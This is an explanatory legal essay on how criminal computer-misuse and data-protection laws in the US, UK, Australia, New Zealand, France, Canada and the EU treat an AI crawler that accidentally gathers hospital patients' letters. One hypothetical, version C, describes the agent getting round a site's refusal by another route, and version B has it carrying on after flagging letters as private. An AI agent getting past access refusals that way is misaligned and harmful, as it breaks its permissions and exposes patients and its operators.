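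In a 2003 article, Kerr wrote that most unauthorised-access statutes require defendants to know both that they were accessing a computer and that they lacked authorisation. Defendants had challenged the fault requirement only in cases about damage, where they admitted knowing they had no authorisation. But his main example was (a)(4), which uses the word "knowingly", so it does not settle the meaning of (a)(2).

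If knowledge is required, the usual American rule, according to Just Security, is that the operator must be aware of the facts that make the conduct criminal but need not know that it is criminal. An operator who has seen a login page and got round it knows the important fact, that access was restricted. Believing that the CFAA covers only foreign spies would not help the operator.

An operator who believes that the hospital meant to publish the letters is making a mistake of fact about the hospital's permission. One who knows that the hospital has blocked their IP address, but thinks such blocks have no legal effect, has a weaker defence. They know the facts and are mistaken only about what "authorization" means in the Act, and *Rehaif* probably would not excuse a mistake about the meaning of the criminal statute itself.

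Suspicion does not count as knowledge unless it amounts to wilful blindness. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law-firm advisory, warns that a company might meet the mental-state requirement by running capable agents while deliberately avoiding finding out how they do their work. A company that fails to read the logs because nobody thought of it is not wilfully blind.

### When federal prosecutors will bring a charge

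Federal prosecutors already follow a version of the knowledge requirement. The Justice Department rewrote its charging policy in May 2022 in response to *Van Buren*, according to Kaufman & Canoles' *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations* (2022). The policy text in the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for its lawyers, still carried the 2022 date in May 2026.

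Under that policy, prosecutors will not charge access without authorisation unless the defendant "knew of the facts" that made it unauthorised at the time. They must also show that nobody with the power to give permission had allowed the defendant to use the computer under any circumstances. To charge a defendant with exceeding authorised access, they must show that code or configuration divided the computer into areas, and that the defendant entered an area they were not allowed to access. A contract or an employer's policy cannot create that division.

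The Justice Manual lists three kinds of evidence that a defendant knew the relevant facts:

- technology meant to limit access, even if it failed
- messages that unambiguously told the defendant to keep out
- the defendant's own words or behaviour.

A hospital portal with a faulty login could provide the first kind, but a server with no login or other restriction could not. The policy also treats a written demand to stop as withdrawing authorisation, if the defendant received and understood it. For pages that anyone can open, this is harsher on scrapers than *hiQ*, where the Ninth Circuit thought such a letter probably made no difference.

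Prosecutors must also consider whether a case is worth bringing. The case for prosecution is stronger if the information is sensitive, as patients' letters would be, or if there is a need to deter a new kind of crime. Prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing good-faith security research.

The policy protects operators less than a statute or a court ruling would. It gives defendants no rights, so a judge cannot dismiss a case because prosecutors ignored it, and the department can rewrite it at any time. It does not bind state prosecutors or companies that sue under the CFAA. A June 2026 executive order directs the Attorney General to give priority to intrusions that use AI, but Alston & Bird note that the order does not widen the CFAA.

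### A harvester with no intent to defraud

Civil cases can also show how judges infer intent, because a company suing under the CFAA must prove a violation of the criminal provisions. The most useful one for scrapers is *Fidlar Technologies v. LPS Real Estate Data Solutions, Inc.* (2016), decided by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago.

Fidlar made software that let customers view county land records. LPS, a property-data company, paid 82 counties for unlimited access. Some counties charged extra for each page a customer printed, and Fidlar's viewing program did not allow downloads. LPS studied the messages the program sent to the server, then wrote its own program to send the same requests in bulk and save the results. LPS's program did not send the messages that recorded activity for billing. Over about two years, LPS collected large numbers of records without paying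 print fees.

Fidlar claimed that this was fraud under (a)(4), which requires a specific intent to deceive or cheat. The judges held that no reasonable jury could find that intent. LPS had used its harvester even in counties that charged no print fee. It had kept paying for unlimited subscriptions when a cheaper plan would have done, and every request carried the identifier the county had given LPS. Its staff testified that they wanted speed and thought the fees applied only to printing. The county agreements did not ban harvesting.

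Fidlar's own behaviour also counted against it. It had not stopped two of LPS's competitors from using similar tools, although it knew they were doing so. One of its employees had written in an email that a "simple disclaimer" would make the practice illegal.

The judges also rejected a claim under (a)(5)(A). They held that downloading records "without leaving a trace" was not damage, because LPS had not changed any data or disrupted the service.

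*Fidlar* is encouraging for operators, but it does not answer the question about authorisation, because LPS had permission to see the records and the dispute was about how it had collected them. The same kinds of evidence would still be useful in an (a)(2) case. A crawler that identifies its owner in every request suggests that the operator believes the access is allowed. Disguising the crawler as an ordinary browser and repeatedly changing its IP address looks less innocent, although some operators do this only to avoid rate limits.

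*Using Scraper to Harvest Records Isn’t Fraudulent Access Under CFAA*, a comment on the case on Eric Goldman's blog, raised the question of whether access by an automated device can be fraudulent in the usual sense. The judges did not address that question and looked for intent in the people who had designed and used the program.

### California and Illinois

States have their own computer-crime laws, some with less demanding fault requirements. *Section 502* (2024) of the California Penal Code has two offences that could apply to the hospital letters. Subdivision (c)(2) covers a person who "knowingly accesses and without permission takes, copies, or makes use of any data". Subdivision (c)(7) covers a person who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer, or causes someone or something else to access it. An operator who leaves the requests to an AI agent could be causing such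 access.

In (c)(2), "knowingly" comes directly before "accesses", while "without permission" comes later, before "takes". A prosecutor could therefore argue that the operator need only have known that the software was accessing a computer. That argument is harder to make under (c)(7), where "knowingly and without permission" comes before "accesses". Under either provision, the defence would answer that lack of permission separates crime from ordinary browsing, so the operator should also have to know that permission was lacking. *Ruan* follows that reasoning, but it interprets a federal statute and does not bind California's courts when they interpret a state one.

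Copying matters more in California than under federal law. A first offence of access under (c)(7) carries only a fine of up to $1,000 if it causes no injury or expense. Taking or copying data under (c)(2) can bring up to three years in custody. Most scrapers save what they open, so they fall under (c)(2).

A recent decision narrows that provision. In the California Court of Appeal's *Diana Maria Teran v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2025), prosecutors had charged an adviser in the district attorney's office for sending a colleague court rulings about sheriff's deputies. They said she had learned of the cases in an earlier job at the sheriff's department. The rulings were public, but the prosecutors argued that this made no difference. At the hearing, they said that giving the same documents to her own defence lawyers would be another violation.

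The judges held that (c)(2) does not cover the use of purely public records. They reasoned that requiring permission makes sense only if the computer's owner has some right to control how people use the data. This reasoning helps a company that collects published spending figures much more than one that copies patients' letters, which a hospital plainly has a right to control.

Illinois uses a lower standard for one kind of computer tampering. The provision at issue in *Fidlar* applies to a person who knowingly and without authorisation inserts a program into a computer, "knowing or having reason to know" that it may cause loss. "Having reason to know" is close to negligence, but it applies to the loss caused by the program, not to whether the access was authorised. Fidlar lost on this claim too, because LPS believed it owed no print fees and so had no reason to know it was causing a loss.

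### Versions A to D under American law

Because the hospital letters were not behind a login, it is doubtful that a federal court would find that opening them was unauthorised. Even if it did, the company should not be guilty under (a)(2) in version A, where nobody notices the letters. It was looking for spending figures, and none of its staff knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. It would be at risk only if the court held that intending to request the pages was enough. The wording of California's (c)(2) makes that argument somewhat easier for a prosecutor.

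In version B, the agent records that the letters look private and carries on. If no employee reads the log, the position under (a)(2) is probably the same as in version A. An employee who reads it during the crawl and lets the agent continue faces a greater risk of liability for the later letters, as the Senate Committee's remarks on withdrawing suggest. Even then, the employee might know that a letter is private without knowing that access to it is unauthorised. Failing to check the log might be reckless, but recklessness is not enough for (a)(2).

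Version C, in which the site refuses the agent's requests and the agent finds another route, is the riskiest for the company. If staff told the agent to get past refusals, or watched it do so and left it running, a prosecutor could use the refusal as evidence that staff knew the relevant facts. If the agent acted on its own and nobody saw, intent is much harder to prove. Alston & Bird think that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change that. Cohen and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

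In version D, staff find the letters a month later and keep them. Keeping them is not an offence under (a)(2), which punishes obtaining information. The CFAA does punish keeping information under (a)(1), but only if the information is a certain kind of national-security secret. If staff return to the server for more letters, that is a new access, made knowing what is there.

California's law could reach further, because (c)(2) covers anyone who "makes use of" data without permission. Leaving the letters untouched on a disk is probably not use, but adding them to a product might be. The prosecution would still have to prove that the company knowingly accessed the data. In *Teran*, prosecutors tried to combine access in one year with use several years later. The judges dismissed the case because the records were public, so they did not decide whether access and later use could be combined in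 this way for private records.

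## Where do other countries require knowledge, and where is recklessness enough?

American courts have not settled whether an operator must know that the access was unauthorised. Statutes in the United Kingdom, Australia and New South Wales require knowledge, while New Zealand's also accepts recklessness. The French and Canadian statutes use older words for dishonesty, which leave more to judges' interpretation.

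A small change to version B of the hospital-spending crawl shows the differences. Suppose an engineer at the company looks at the results while the agent is still running and sees a letter with a patient's name on it. She thinks the hospital may have put it online by mistake, but it could also be a specimen letter with an invented name. She is busy, so she lets the agent carry on, and it opens more letters.

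### Knowledge in the United Kingdom

Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, the prosecution must prove that a person caused a computer to perform a function, intending to secure access to a program or data. It must also prove that the person knew at the time that the intended access was unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years.

A person can commit this offence without gaining access. Someone who enters a stolen password with the necessary intent and knowledge is guilty even if the password no longer works, because they made a computer check it. But someone who reaches even a very private file is not guilty if they never meant to get anything without permission.

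The intent need not be directed at particular data, a particular kind of data or a particular computer. A hacker who breaks in to see what is there therefore cannot escape liability by saying that he had no specific file in mind, and neither could a company that told its agent to fetch any patient records it could find. That company would probably know that no hospital would consent. The company in the hospital-spending crawl differs because it wanted published figures and had no reason to think that the hospitals objected to people reading them.

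An English court would probably not convict the engineer. She suspected that the letters were private, and English courts do not treat suspicion as knowledge. The prosecution would have to show that she was sure the hospital had not agreed to this access, or that she deliberately avoided finding out.

Timing is a second obstacle for the prosecution. Section 1 requires knowledge when the person causes the computer to act, and the engineer saw the letter only after the agent had started. A prosecutor would have to argue that she caused the later requests by leaving it running. Section 3 of the Act, which covers damage, defines an "act" to include a series of acts, but section 1 has no such wording. This problem would not arise if the agent had paused and she had clicked to approve the next batch.

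Someone who honestly believed that the hospital had published the letters would have a complete defence, even if the belief was foolish, because they would not know that consent was missing. Someone who knew that the hospital objected, but thought the Act protected only files with passwords, would have no such defence.

Recklessness is enough for part of the section 3 offence, which carries up to ten years in prison. The person must know that their act is unauthorised, but need only be reckless as to whether it will impair a computer or hinder access to data. For example, a crawler might send a hospital so many requests that its booking system stops working for an hour. The operator must have known that the requests were unauthorised, but need only have been reckless about the stoppage.

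Section 3ZA, added in 2015, has the same structure. It covers serious damage, including disruption to health services, and carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment in the worst cases. Even under this section, an operator who only suspected that they lacked permission has not committed the offence.

### Knowledge in Australia and New South Wales

Australia's main federal access offence is section 478.1 of the Criminal Code, set out in the *Criminal Code Act 1995*. It applies to a person who intentionally causes unauthorised access to restricted data and knows that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is again two years.

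The Australian offence covers only restricted data, and data is restricted only if an access control system protects it. No such system protected the hospital letters, so they fall outside the offence whatever anyone knew or intended. The Parliament of Australia's *Hackers, Fraudsters and Botnets*, a committee report on cybercrime, lists the offence under the heading "Hacking password protected data".

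If the letters had been behind a login, the engineer's doubts would still not be enough to convict her, because section 478.1 requires knowledge instead of recklessness, the Code's default.

Section 476.2 also provides that access does not become unauthorised merely because the person had an ulterior purpose, which is close to what the US Supreme Court decided in *Van Buren*. Under the same section, a person causes unauthorised access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it.

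The second rule could matter a good deal for AI agents. The prosecution does not have to show that the operator's conduct was the only or last cause of the access, even if the operator argues that the agent caused it by choosing the address, or that the company that built the agent did. Giving an agent a goal and an internet connection would probably be a substantial contribution to any access the agent then gains. More than one person can contribute substantially to the same access, so a firm that hosts the agent for a customer might also have caused it.

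This makes the physical part of the offence easier to prove, but the operator must still have intended the access and known that it was unauthorised. New Zealand and Canada reach much the same result on causation by covering a person who acts "directly or indirectly".

The Australian offences date from the *Cybercrime Act 2001*, which defined access to include the display of data by a computer. Reading a letter on a screen therefore counts as access, even if nobody saves it.

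In New South Wales, section 308H of the Crimes Act 1900 is almost the same as the federal offence. It covers unauthorised access to restricted data, requires both intention and knowledge, and carries up to two years in prison. Knowledge is the usual standard in that part of the Act. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Section 308D Crimes Act 1900* describes an offence of modifying data, which also requires the person to know that the modification is unauthorised.

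### Recklessness in New Zealand

Section 252 of New Zealand's *Crimes Act 1961* applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer system without authorisation, knowing that they are not authorised or "being reckless as to whether or not" they are. The offence applies even if the system has no security measures. The maximum sentence is two years, the same as in Britain, so New Zealand's lower standard of fault does not come with a lighter penalty.

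Parliament added the offence in 2003. Clive Elliott KC's *Computer Crimes* describes the proposal of November 2000, which already included recklessness.

The Crimes Act does not define "reckless". In *Cameron v R* (2017), a drugs case, New Zealand's Supreme Court held that a person is reckless about a circumstance if they recognise a real possibility that it exists and it is unreasonable to go ahead anyway. This test is close to the English one in *R v G*.

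The engineer would be at much greater risk of conviction in Wellington than in London. A Wellington prosecutor could rely on the fact that the engineer saw the patient's name and thought the hospital might have made a mistake. The court would then have to decide whether it was reasonable for her to let the agent continue, given that she could have paused it in seconds, the letters were about people's health, and the company did not need them. A London prosecutor with the same evidence would still have to prove that the engineer knew the hospital had not consented.

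A mistaken belief in permission can also have different legal effects under the two standards. A person who sincerely believes that they have permission, and sees no real chance of being wrong, is neither knowing nor reckless. But many people who believe they have permission also have doubts. Saying "I thought it was probably fine" is close to a defence in the UK, where the offence requires knowledge, but it is close to an admission in New Zealand, where recklessness is enough.

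An operator who never thought about permission is at most negligent, which is not enough under section 252. The company in version A is therefore probably safe in New Zealand too, unless somebody recognised at launch that the crawl might open things without permission.

It is less clear that opening an exposed record is unauthorised. Section 252 concerns authorisation to access a computer system, and it does not apply to someone who is allowed to use the system but does so for the wrong purpose. The defence could argue that a hospital's public web server is open to everyone, so reading a misplaced letter on it is at most a misuse of access the reader already had. The prosecution could reply that the Act defines a computer system to include any part of one, as well as stored data, and that the public has no permission to access the part that holds the letters.

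Corkery (2016), in *Debugging Computer Crime*, a University of Otago dissertation on these offences, gives some support to the prosecution. Similarly, under the bill's explanatory note, employees are not protected if they enter a part of their employer's system that is closed to them. But Corkery found that the Act leaves the meaning of authorisation almost entirely to individual judges, and few reported cases deal with it. In 2011 police recorded 47 offences of access without authorisation nationally, against 347 of access for a dishonest purpose. In one of the few section 252 convictions Corkery describes, a man had guessed his estranged wife's Facebook password. The decision is unreported, so the court's reasons are not available.

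New Zealand also accepts recklessness about permission in section 250, which covers damage and carries a maximum sentence of seven years. An operator who only suspected that its crawler's requests were unauthorised could be guilty under that section if the crawler stopped the hospital's booking system, but would not be guilty under section 3 of the British Act.

The rule is more favourable to the defendant when the access has a dishonest purpose. Section 249 carries up to seven years in prison for accessing a computer and thereby dishonestly gaining a benefit or causing a loss. Under the model jury questions for loss cases in the Courts of New Zealand's *Accessing computer system for dishonest purpose*, jurors must acquit unless they are sure that the defendant did not genuinely believe he had authority to cause the loss. Corkery points out that the access need not be unauthorised under section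 249. A company that sold patients' letters could therefore face this charge even if a court decided that anyone was free to use the server.

### Entering and remaining in France

Article 323-1 of the French penal code punishes anyone who enters or remains in a data-processing system *frauduleusement* (fraudulently). A 2023 law raised the maximum penalty from the two years in prison and €60,000 fine in the code's 2015 version to three years and €100,000.

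The prosecution need not prove trickery, although the word suggests it. Bourlier explains in *Intrusion frauduleuse dans un Système de Traitement Automatisé de Données*, a university course handout, that the word refers to the offender's awareness that they were not authorised to enter or remain. On that definition, the French standard is close to the British one, and the engineer's suspicion does not seem to be enough.

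The main difference is that French law also criminalises remaining in a system. In April 1994 the Paris court of appeal held that a person who entered by accident or with permission can still be guilty of remaining if they then stayed fraudulently. The offence can therefore cover someone who learns the truth only after entering. If the engineer had seen enough letters to be sure that the hospital never meant to publish them, a prosecutor could charge the company with staying in the system once she knew, without having to prove that she caused the agent's later requests in the British sense.

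A scraper may not "remain" anywhere, since each request takes a fraction of a second. A court could look at the whole visit, or treat every request made after the discovery as a new fraudulent entry. Prosecutors can charge both entering and remaining, as they did against Olivier Laurelli, a blogger whose summons Université Paris-Saclay reproduces.

Someone who mistakenly believes that a site is open to everyone has a defence, because they lack the awareness that *frauduleusement* requires. The absence of access controls helps to prove such a belief. In October 2002 the Paris court of appeal held that using an ordinary web browser to reach data on a site full of security flaws was not an offence. Bourlier attributes the result to a failure to prove fraudulent intent, and adds that such flaws do not excuse a person who knowingly stays.

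French law may also apply to version D, in which staff find the letters a month later and keep them. Under Article 323-3, fraudulently extracting, holding, copying or passing on data contained in a system carries up to five years in prison and a fine of €150,000. Staff who keep letters they know the hospital never meant to release are arguably holding them fraudulently. The defence could answer that the article covers only data inside the hospital's system, and that the staff have only a copy on their own system.

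### Colour of right in Canada

Section 342.1 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) applies to anyone who "fraudulently and without colour of right" obtains a computer service. A computer service includes the retrieval of data, so requesting a page from a server could qualify. The section mentions no security measure. The maximum sentence is ten years, far longer than for simple access in the other countries covered here, although prosecutors can instead charge it as a less serious summary offence.

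The prosecution has to prove both halves of the phrase, as Koutsogiannis (2017), a Montreal lawyer, emphasises. *Cybercrime and the Criminal Code*, the federal police (RCMP) explanation for the public, leaves out the second half and describes the offence as fraudulently gaining access to a computer system without authorisation.

Colour of right is an old idea from the law of theft. The Criminal Law Notebook's *Colour of Right* defines it as an honest belief in a state of facts, or of civil law, that would make the person innocent if it were true.

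A case in The eQuality Project's *Selected Case Law* illustrates a mistake of fact. Prosecutors charged a man with using his neighbour's wifi without consent and with much more serious online crimes. He said he thought the signal came from his landlord's router. The court convicted him of the other crimes but acquitted him over the wifi. Similarly, an operator who honestly thought the hospital had published its letters would have colour of right.

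Because colour of right can rest on a mistake about civil law, an operator could also argue that they believed putting a page on the open web gives everyone a licence to copy it. That belief concerns copyright and contract, so it could count as colour of right even if a judge in a civil case would reject it. A belief that section 342.1 covers only password theft would not help, because it is a mistake about the criminal law.

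It is harder to say whether the engineer would be guilty in Canada. Since she was unsure whether the company should have the letters, she could hardly claim an honest belief that it was entitled to them. But the prosecution would also have to show that she acted fraudulently, and letting a search for public spending figures finish is not obviously dishonest. She seems safer than she would be in New Zealand, but less clearly safe than in Britain.

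### Versions A to D compared

In versions B and C, only the software receives the warning or refusal. The table therefore shows the outcome if an employee had seen it at the time and let the agent continue. It also assumes that a court would treat opening the letters as unauthorised wherever the law requires no barrier.

| Country | Barrier needed? | Fault about permission | A: nobody notices | B: log line seen | C: refusal seen | D: letters kept |
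|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No | Knowledge | No offence | Only if the employee was sure there was no consent | Likely offence if the refusal was clearly about permission | No offence under section 1 |
| Australia (federal) | Yes | Knowledge | No offence | No offence | Possible if an access control made the refusal and the employee knew what it meant | No offence under section 478.1 |
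| New South Wales | Yes | Knowledge | No offence | No offence | As for federal law | No offence under section 308H |
| New Zealand | No | Knowledge or recklessness | No offence, unless staff saw the risk at launch | Likely offence if carrying on was unreasonable | Likely offence, even if the employee had doubts | No offence under section 252 |
| France | No | Awareness of having no permission | No offence | Possible, for remaining | Likely offence if the employee understood the refusal | Possible, under article 323-3 |
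| Canada | No | Fraudulently, and without colour of right | No offence | Doubtful | Possible, unless the employee honestly believed in a right to the data | No offence under section 342.1 |

The choice between knowledge and recklessness matters most in version B, because the log line gives an employee reason to suspect a problem but doesn't show whether the hospital consented. It matters less in version C, because the server's "forbidden" response gives the employee something close to knowledge. An employee who thought the server was only limiting the agent's speed would lack the knowledge required in London. A court in Wellington would also consider whether they had recognised that the response might mean something else.

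In version D, a British prosecutor might also argue that staff who open the saved letters a month later are accessing data that only the hospital is entitled to control. Under the Computer Misuse Act, a person secures access to data by having any computer display it, and that could include the company's own. This argument seems a stretch, since a company normally decides who may open the files on its own disks.

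More than one of these laws can apply to the same crawl. The British Act covers access to data on a computer in the United Kingdom even if the operator was abroad. If an engineer in Wellington sends her company's AI agent to a hospital server in Leeds, an English court could try her, but could convict her only if she knew the access was unauthorised.

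## Do privacy laws punish a collector who did not mean to collect?

In most of the countries compared so far, staff who find patients' letters in their company's files a month after a crawl commit no computer-misuse offence by keeping them. Privacy law is stricter because it covers what people do with personal data as well as how they got it. A company with a good defence to a hacking charge may still face prosecution or a fine over the same letters.

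The privacy crimes described below require at least recklessness, but an EU data-protection regulator can fine a company that was negligent. Prosecutors must prove a crime in court, and the court can convict individual employees as well as companies. A data-protection regulator can impose an administrative fine itself, usually on a company, which may then appeal.

### Obtaining and keeping personal data in Britain

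Section 170 of the UK's *Data Protection Act 2018* makes it an offence to "knowingly or recklessly" obtain or disclose personal data without the consent of the controller. The controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data, so the hospital is the controller of the patients' letters. The only penalty is a fine, whereas unauthorised access under the Computer Misuse Act can bring two years in prison. But the section 170 offence is easier to prove, because recklessness is enough.

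This changes the position of the engineer who suspected the hospital had made a mistake but let the agent carry on. Under section 170, a prosecutor would need to show only that she saw a risk the hospital had not consented, and that it was unreasonable to continue. For personal data, English law is therefore close to New Zealand's.

The section also applies to a person who, "after obtaining personal data", knowingly or recklessly retains it without the consent of whoever was the controller when it was obtained. The wording does not require the data to have been obtained wrongfully. This largely removes the timing problem that protects scrapers elsewhere. Retention, unlike access, continues for as long as the file stays on the disk, so someone who learns a month later what it contains can commit the offence from then on.

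A company that copies personal data for its own purposes becomes the controller of its copy, so a defence lawyer might argue that the company can itself consent to keeping the data. Under the section, one controller's consent is even enough where there are several. But the reference to the controller at the time the data was obtained seems to mean the previous holder, and the retention offence would achieve very little if collectors could give themselves permission.

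The Act has several defences, which the accused must prove. A person can rely on a reasonable belief that they had a legal right to the data, or that the controller would have consented if it had known the circumstances. Obtaining or keeping data is also lawful if it was necessary to prevent or detect crime, required by a law or court order, or justified in the public interest. Journalists, academics, writers and artists who intend to publish need only a reasonable belief that the public interest justified what they did.

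Staff who keep the letters for two days while they contact the hospital could plausibly say the hospital would have agreed to this. That becomes harder to believe after a month of silence, and impossible if the hospital has asked them to delete the files. A reporter might keep a few letters to prove that a hospital had exposed its patients, but a company compiling spending figures has no comparable reason to keep them.

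Parliament wrote a specific defence for researchers who test whether supposedly anonymous data can identify people. They must notify the regulator or the controller without undue delay, and within 72 hours where feasible. No equivalent defence covers someone who stumbles on letters that already include patients' names, so they must rely on the general defences.

Section 170 builds on an offence in the Data Protection Act 1998, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Data Protection Act 2018*. Forbes Solicitors' *The Issue of Criminality Under Data Protection* describes a prosecution under the 1998 Act. A customer service officer had searched her employer's case-management system 67 times in 2017 for reports of antisocial behaviour that she did not need for her job.

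She had chosen each search herself, but nobody at the company in the hospital-spending crawl chose the 40 letters. Prosecutors seem to have used these offences mostly against employees like her, so there is little evidence of how a court would treat automatic collection. The retention offence is easier to apply to a scraper because by that stage a person has decided to keep the data.

### Stored messages in the United States

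The nearest American counterpart is the Stored Communications Act, which protects communications. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 2701. Unlawful access to stored communications*, a person commits an offence if they intentionally access, without authorisation, a facility that provides an electronic communication service, and so obtain a message in "electronic storage". Recklessness is not enough. According to LegalFix's *§ 2701. Unlawful access to stored communications*, the maximum sentence is five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private gain.

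Many exposed records fall outside the Act. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Unlawful Access to Stored Communications* explains that electronic storage means temporary storage while a message is on its way, or a backup kept by the communication service. A letter that a hospital uploaded to its web server is probably neither, though messages between doctors and patients in an online portal might qualify.

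There is also an exception for communications on a system configured so that they are "readily accessible to the general public". *Snow v. DirecTV, Inc* (2006), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, shows how broad the exception can be. Michael Snow ran a website for people sued by companies, including targets of satellite broadcaster DirecTV's anti-piracy campaign. His homepage barred DirecTV and its agents. To read the bulletin board, visitors had to register, choose a password and click to accept terms affirming that they had no connection with DirecTV. Snow alleged that employees of DirecTV and two law firms had done so anyway.

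The judges upheld the dismissal of Snow's claim because, by his own account, anyone willing to click the button could get in. They wrote that if a person broke the Act by following a link after ignoring a warning, "the merely curious would be prosecuted". They contrasted his site with the one in an earlier case, *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines*, where visitors had to enter the name of an eligible employee, which the public did not know.

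*Snow* was a civil case about what a complaint must allege, so the judges did not decide how much screening is enough. Snow told the judges at the hearing that he had also blocked DirecTV's IP addresses, but his complaint did not mention this.

The exception helps someone who opens an exposed record, because the statute refers to how the system is configured, not to what its owner wanted. A portal that shows messages to every visitor is configured that way even if an administrator ticked the wrong box. A prosecutor could argue that Senator Patrick Leahy described an earlier version of the exception as covering systems "designed" to make messages available to the public, and that nobody designed the portal to publish patients' messages. The enacted wording still seems to favour the defence, except perhaps where a visitor needs a long random link, which resembles the employee's name in *Konop*.

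### Crimes of profit or harm in Austria and Germany

EU countries can make breaches of data-protection law a crime, and some have. Austria's offence, reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 63 DSG Datenverarbeitung in Gewinn- oder Schädigungsabsicht*, carries up to a year in prison. It applies to a person who uses, passes on or publishes personal data that someone has a legitimate interest in keeping secret. The person must have obtained the data unlawfully or solely through their job, and must intend to enrich someone unlawfully or aim to harm the individual concerned.

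The privacy group noyb has asked Austrian prosecutors to use this offence against Clearview AI, an American company that scrapes photographs from the internet and sells a face-search service, mainly to police. Clearview claims to hold more than 60 billion photos. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it roughly €100 million in total, and Austria's regulator found that it had acted illegally. noyb says the company ignores the regulators.

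noyb filed its criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in October 2025. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports noyb's view that executives could face personal liability and possibly jail. noyb thinks this would matter most if they travelled to Europe. There is no public sign yet that prosecutors have charged anyone, so the complaint shows how a campaign group reads the law, not how a court does.

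Even if noyb succeeds, the result may not affect accidental collectors much. Clearview gathers faces deliberately to sell a service. The company in the hospital-spending crawl was not looking for the letters it collected, and leaving them on a disk is probably not "using" them. If it sold the letters, prosecutors would still have to show that it had obtained them unlawfully. noyb's case seems to depend on treating a breach of data-protection law as enough to show this.

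The German offences in activeMind.legal's *§ 42 Penal provisions* cover only personal data that is "not publicly accessible". One carries up to two years in prison for processing such data without authorisation, either for payment or with intent to profit or to harm someone. A letter that anyone can open may count as publicly accessible, although a prosecutor could argue that hardly anyone knew where to find it. An open server is a defence to the German hacking charge, and it could also be a defence to the privacy charge.

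### Fines for negligence under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost anything a company does with personal data on a computer, including collecting and storing it. It still applies if the data was not password-protected or the company did not notice what it had collected. For companies based outside the EU, the GDPR covers only some activities, such as monitoring people in the EU, so the rest of this discussion assumes that the company running the crawl is based in the EU.

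Article 83 sets out when regulators can impose fines but does not expressly say whether a company must have been at fault. The EU's highest court answered that question in two judgments on 5 December 2023.

The first was *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. Deutsche Wohnen, a property company whose group held about 163,000 homes, stored tenants' tax, health-insurance and other documents in an electronic archive. In 2017 Berlin's regulator told it to erase documents it no longer needed, but the company replied that it could not, for technical and legal reasons. The regulator fined it about €14.4 million in 2019. A Berlin court dismissed the case, partly because German law required the regulator to attribute the breach to one of the company's representatives.

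The Court of Justice held that a regulator need not identify any individual wrongdoer. A company is liable for breaches by anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf, even if its managers took no part and did not know. Google said in 2010 that its Street View cars had recorded private wifi traffic by mistake. On the Court's reasoning, its managers' ignorance would not by itself prevent a fine.

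But the Court also held that a regulator can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach. Germany, Estonia, Norway and the Council of the EU had argued that countries could allow fines without fault. The Court disagreed because the GDPR's list of factors for deciding on a fine includes intention and negligence and does not mention liability without wrongdoing.

Fault is not hard to establish under this test. A company can be fined if it "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", whether or not it realised that it was breaking the GDPR. Fault depends on what the company must have realised, so an operator who never thought about patients' letters has a weaker defence here than under criminal laws that require awareness of a risk.

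The second judgment concerned Lithuania's National Public Health Centre, which had asked a company to develop an app for monitoring people exposed to Covid-19. The Centre's staff emailed the developer about the questions the app should include. The developer released the app, and 3,802 people used it. The Centre ran short of money and never bought it, but the regulator fined both the Centre and the developer.

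According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the ruling, the Centre could count as a controller even though it had handled none of the data and had not expressly agreed to the release. It would not have been a controller if it had expressly objected beforehand. The Court added that testing an app with real people's data is still processing, so an operator could not avoid the GDPR by calling its crawl a test.

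Controllers can also be penalised for what a processor does, meaning a business that handles data on their behalf. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-683/21, Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (2024), this rule does not apply if the processor acted for its own purposes, departed from the controller's arrangements, or acted in a way that the controller could not reasonably be thought to have agreed to.

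A company that hires a scraping firm could therefore face a fine for what the firm collects on its behalf. It would have a better defence if the firm secretly kept the letters to train its own AI model. The AI agent cannot be a processor, because under the GDPR only people, companies and public bodies can have that role.

### Why health data raises the stakes

Companies often rely on a "legitimate interest" to justify collecting personal data without consent. They must need the data for that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Health data needs more than a legitimate interest, because Article 9 prohibits processing it unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the patient having clearly made the information public. A hospital exposing records by mistake does not satisfy either of these exceptions.

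A breach of Article 9 can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is twice the maximum for many other breaches. Regulators must consider the kind of data involved when deciding whether to impose a fine and its size.

The prohibition is awkward for anyone running a large crawl, because a scraper has to download a page before it can check whether the page contains health data. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, published its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The guidelines describe scraping as large-scale processing that often happens without people's knowledge.

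According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026), the draft guidelines accept that collecting sensitive data incidentally is not automatically unlawful, but the operator must be able to show concrete safeguards before, during and after training. Using filters, replacing names with codes, publishing a list of scraped sites and letting people opt out all count in the operator's favour.

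Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits the board with admitting that a controller may not always know what it has collected, but objects that the board's requirements don't always allow for this. The objection seems partly right, because an operator cannot promise to delete every patient's letter if its filters don't recognise them all. But it can still search for the obvious ones, and the difficulty of finding the rest doesn't seem a good reason not to.

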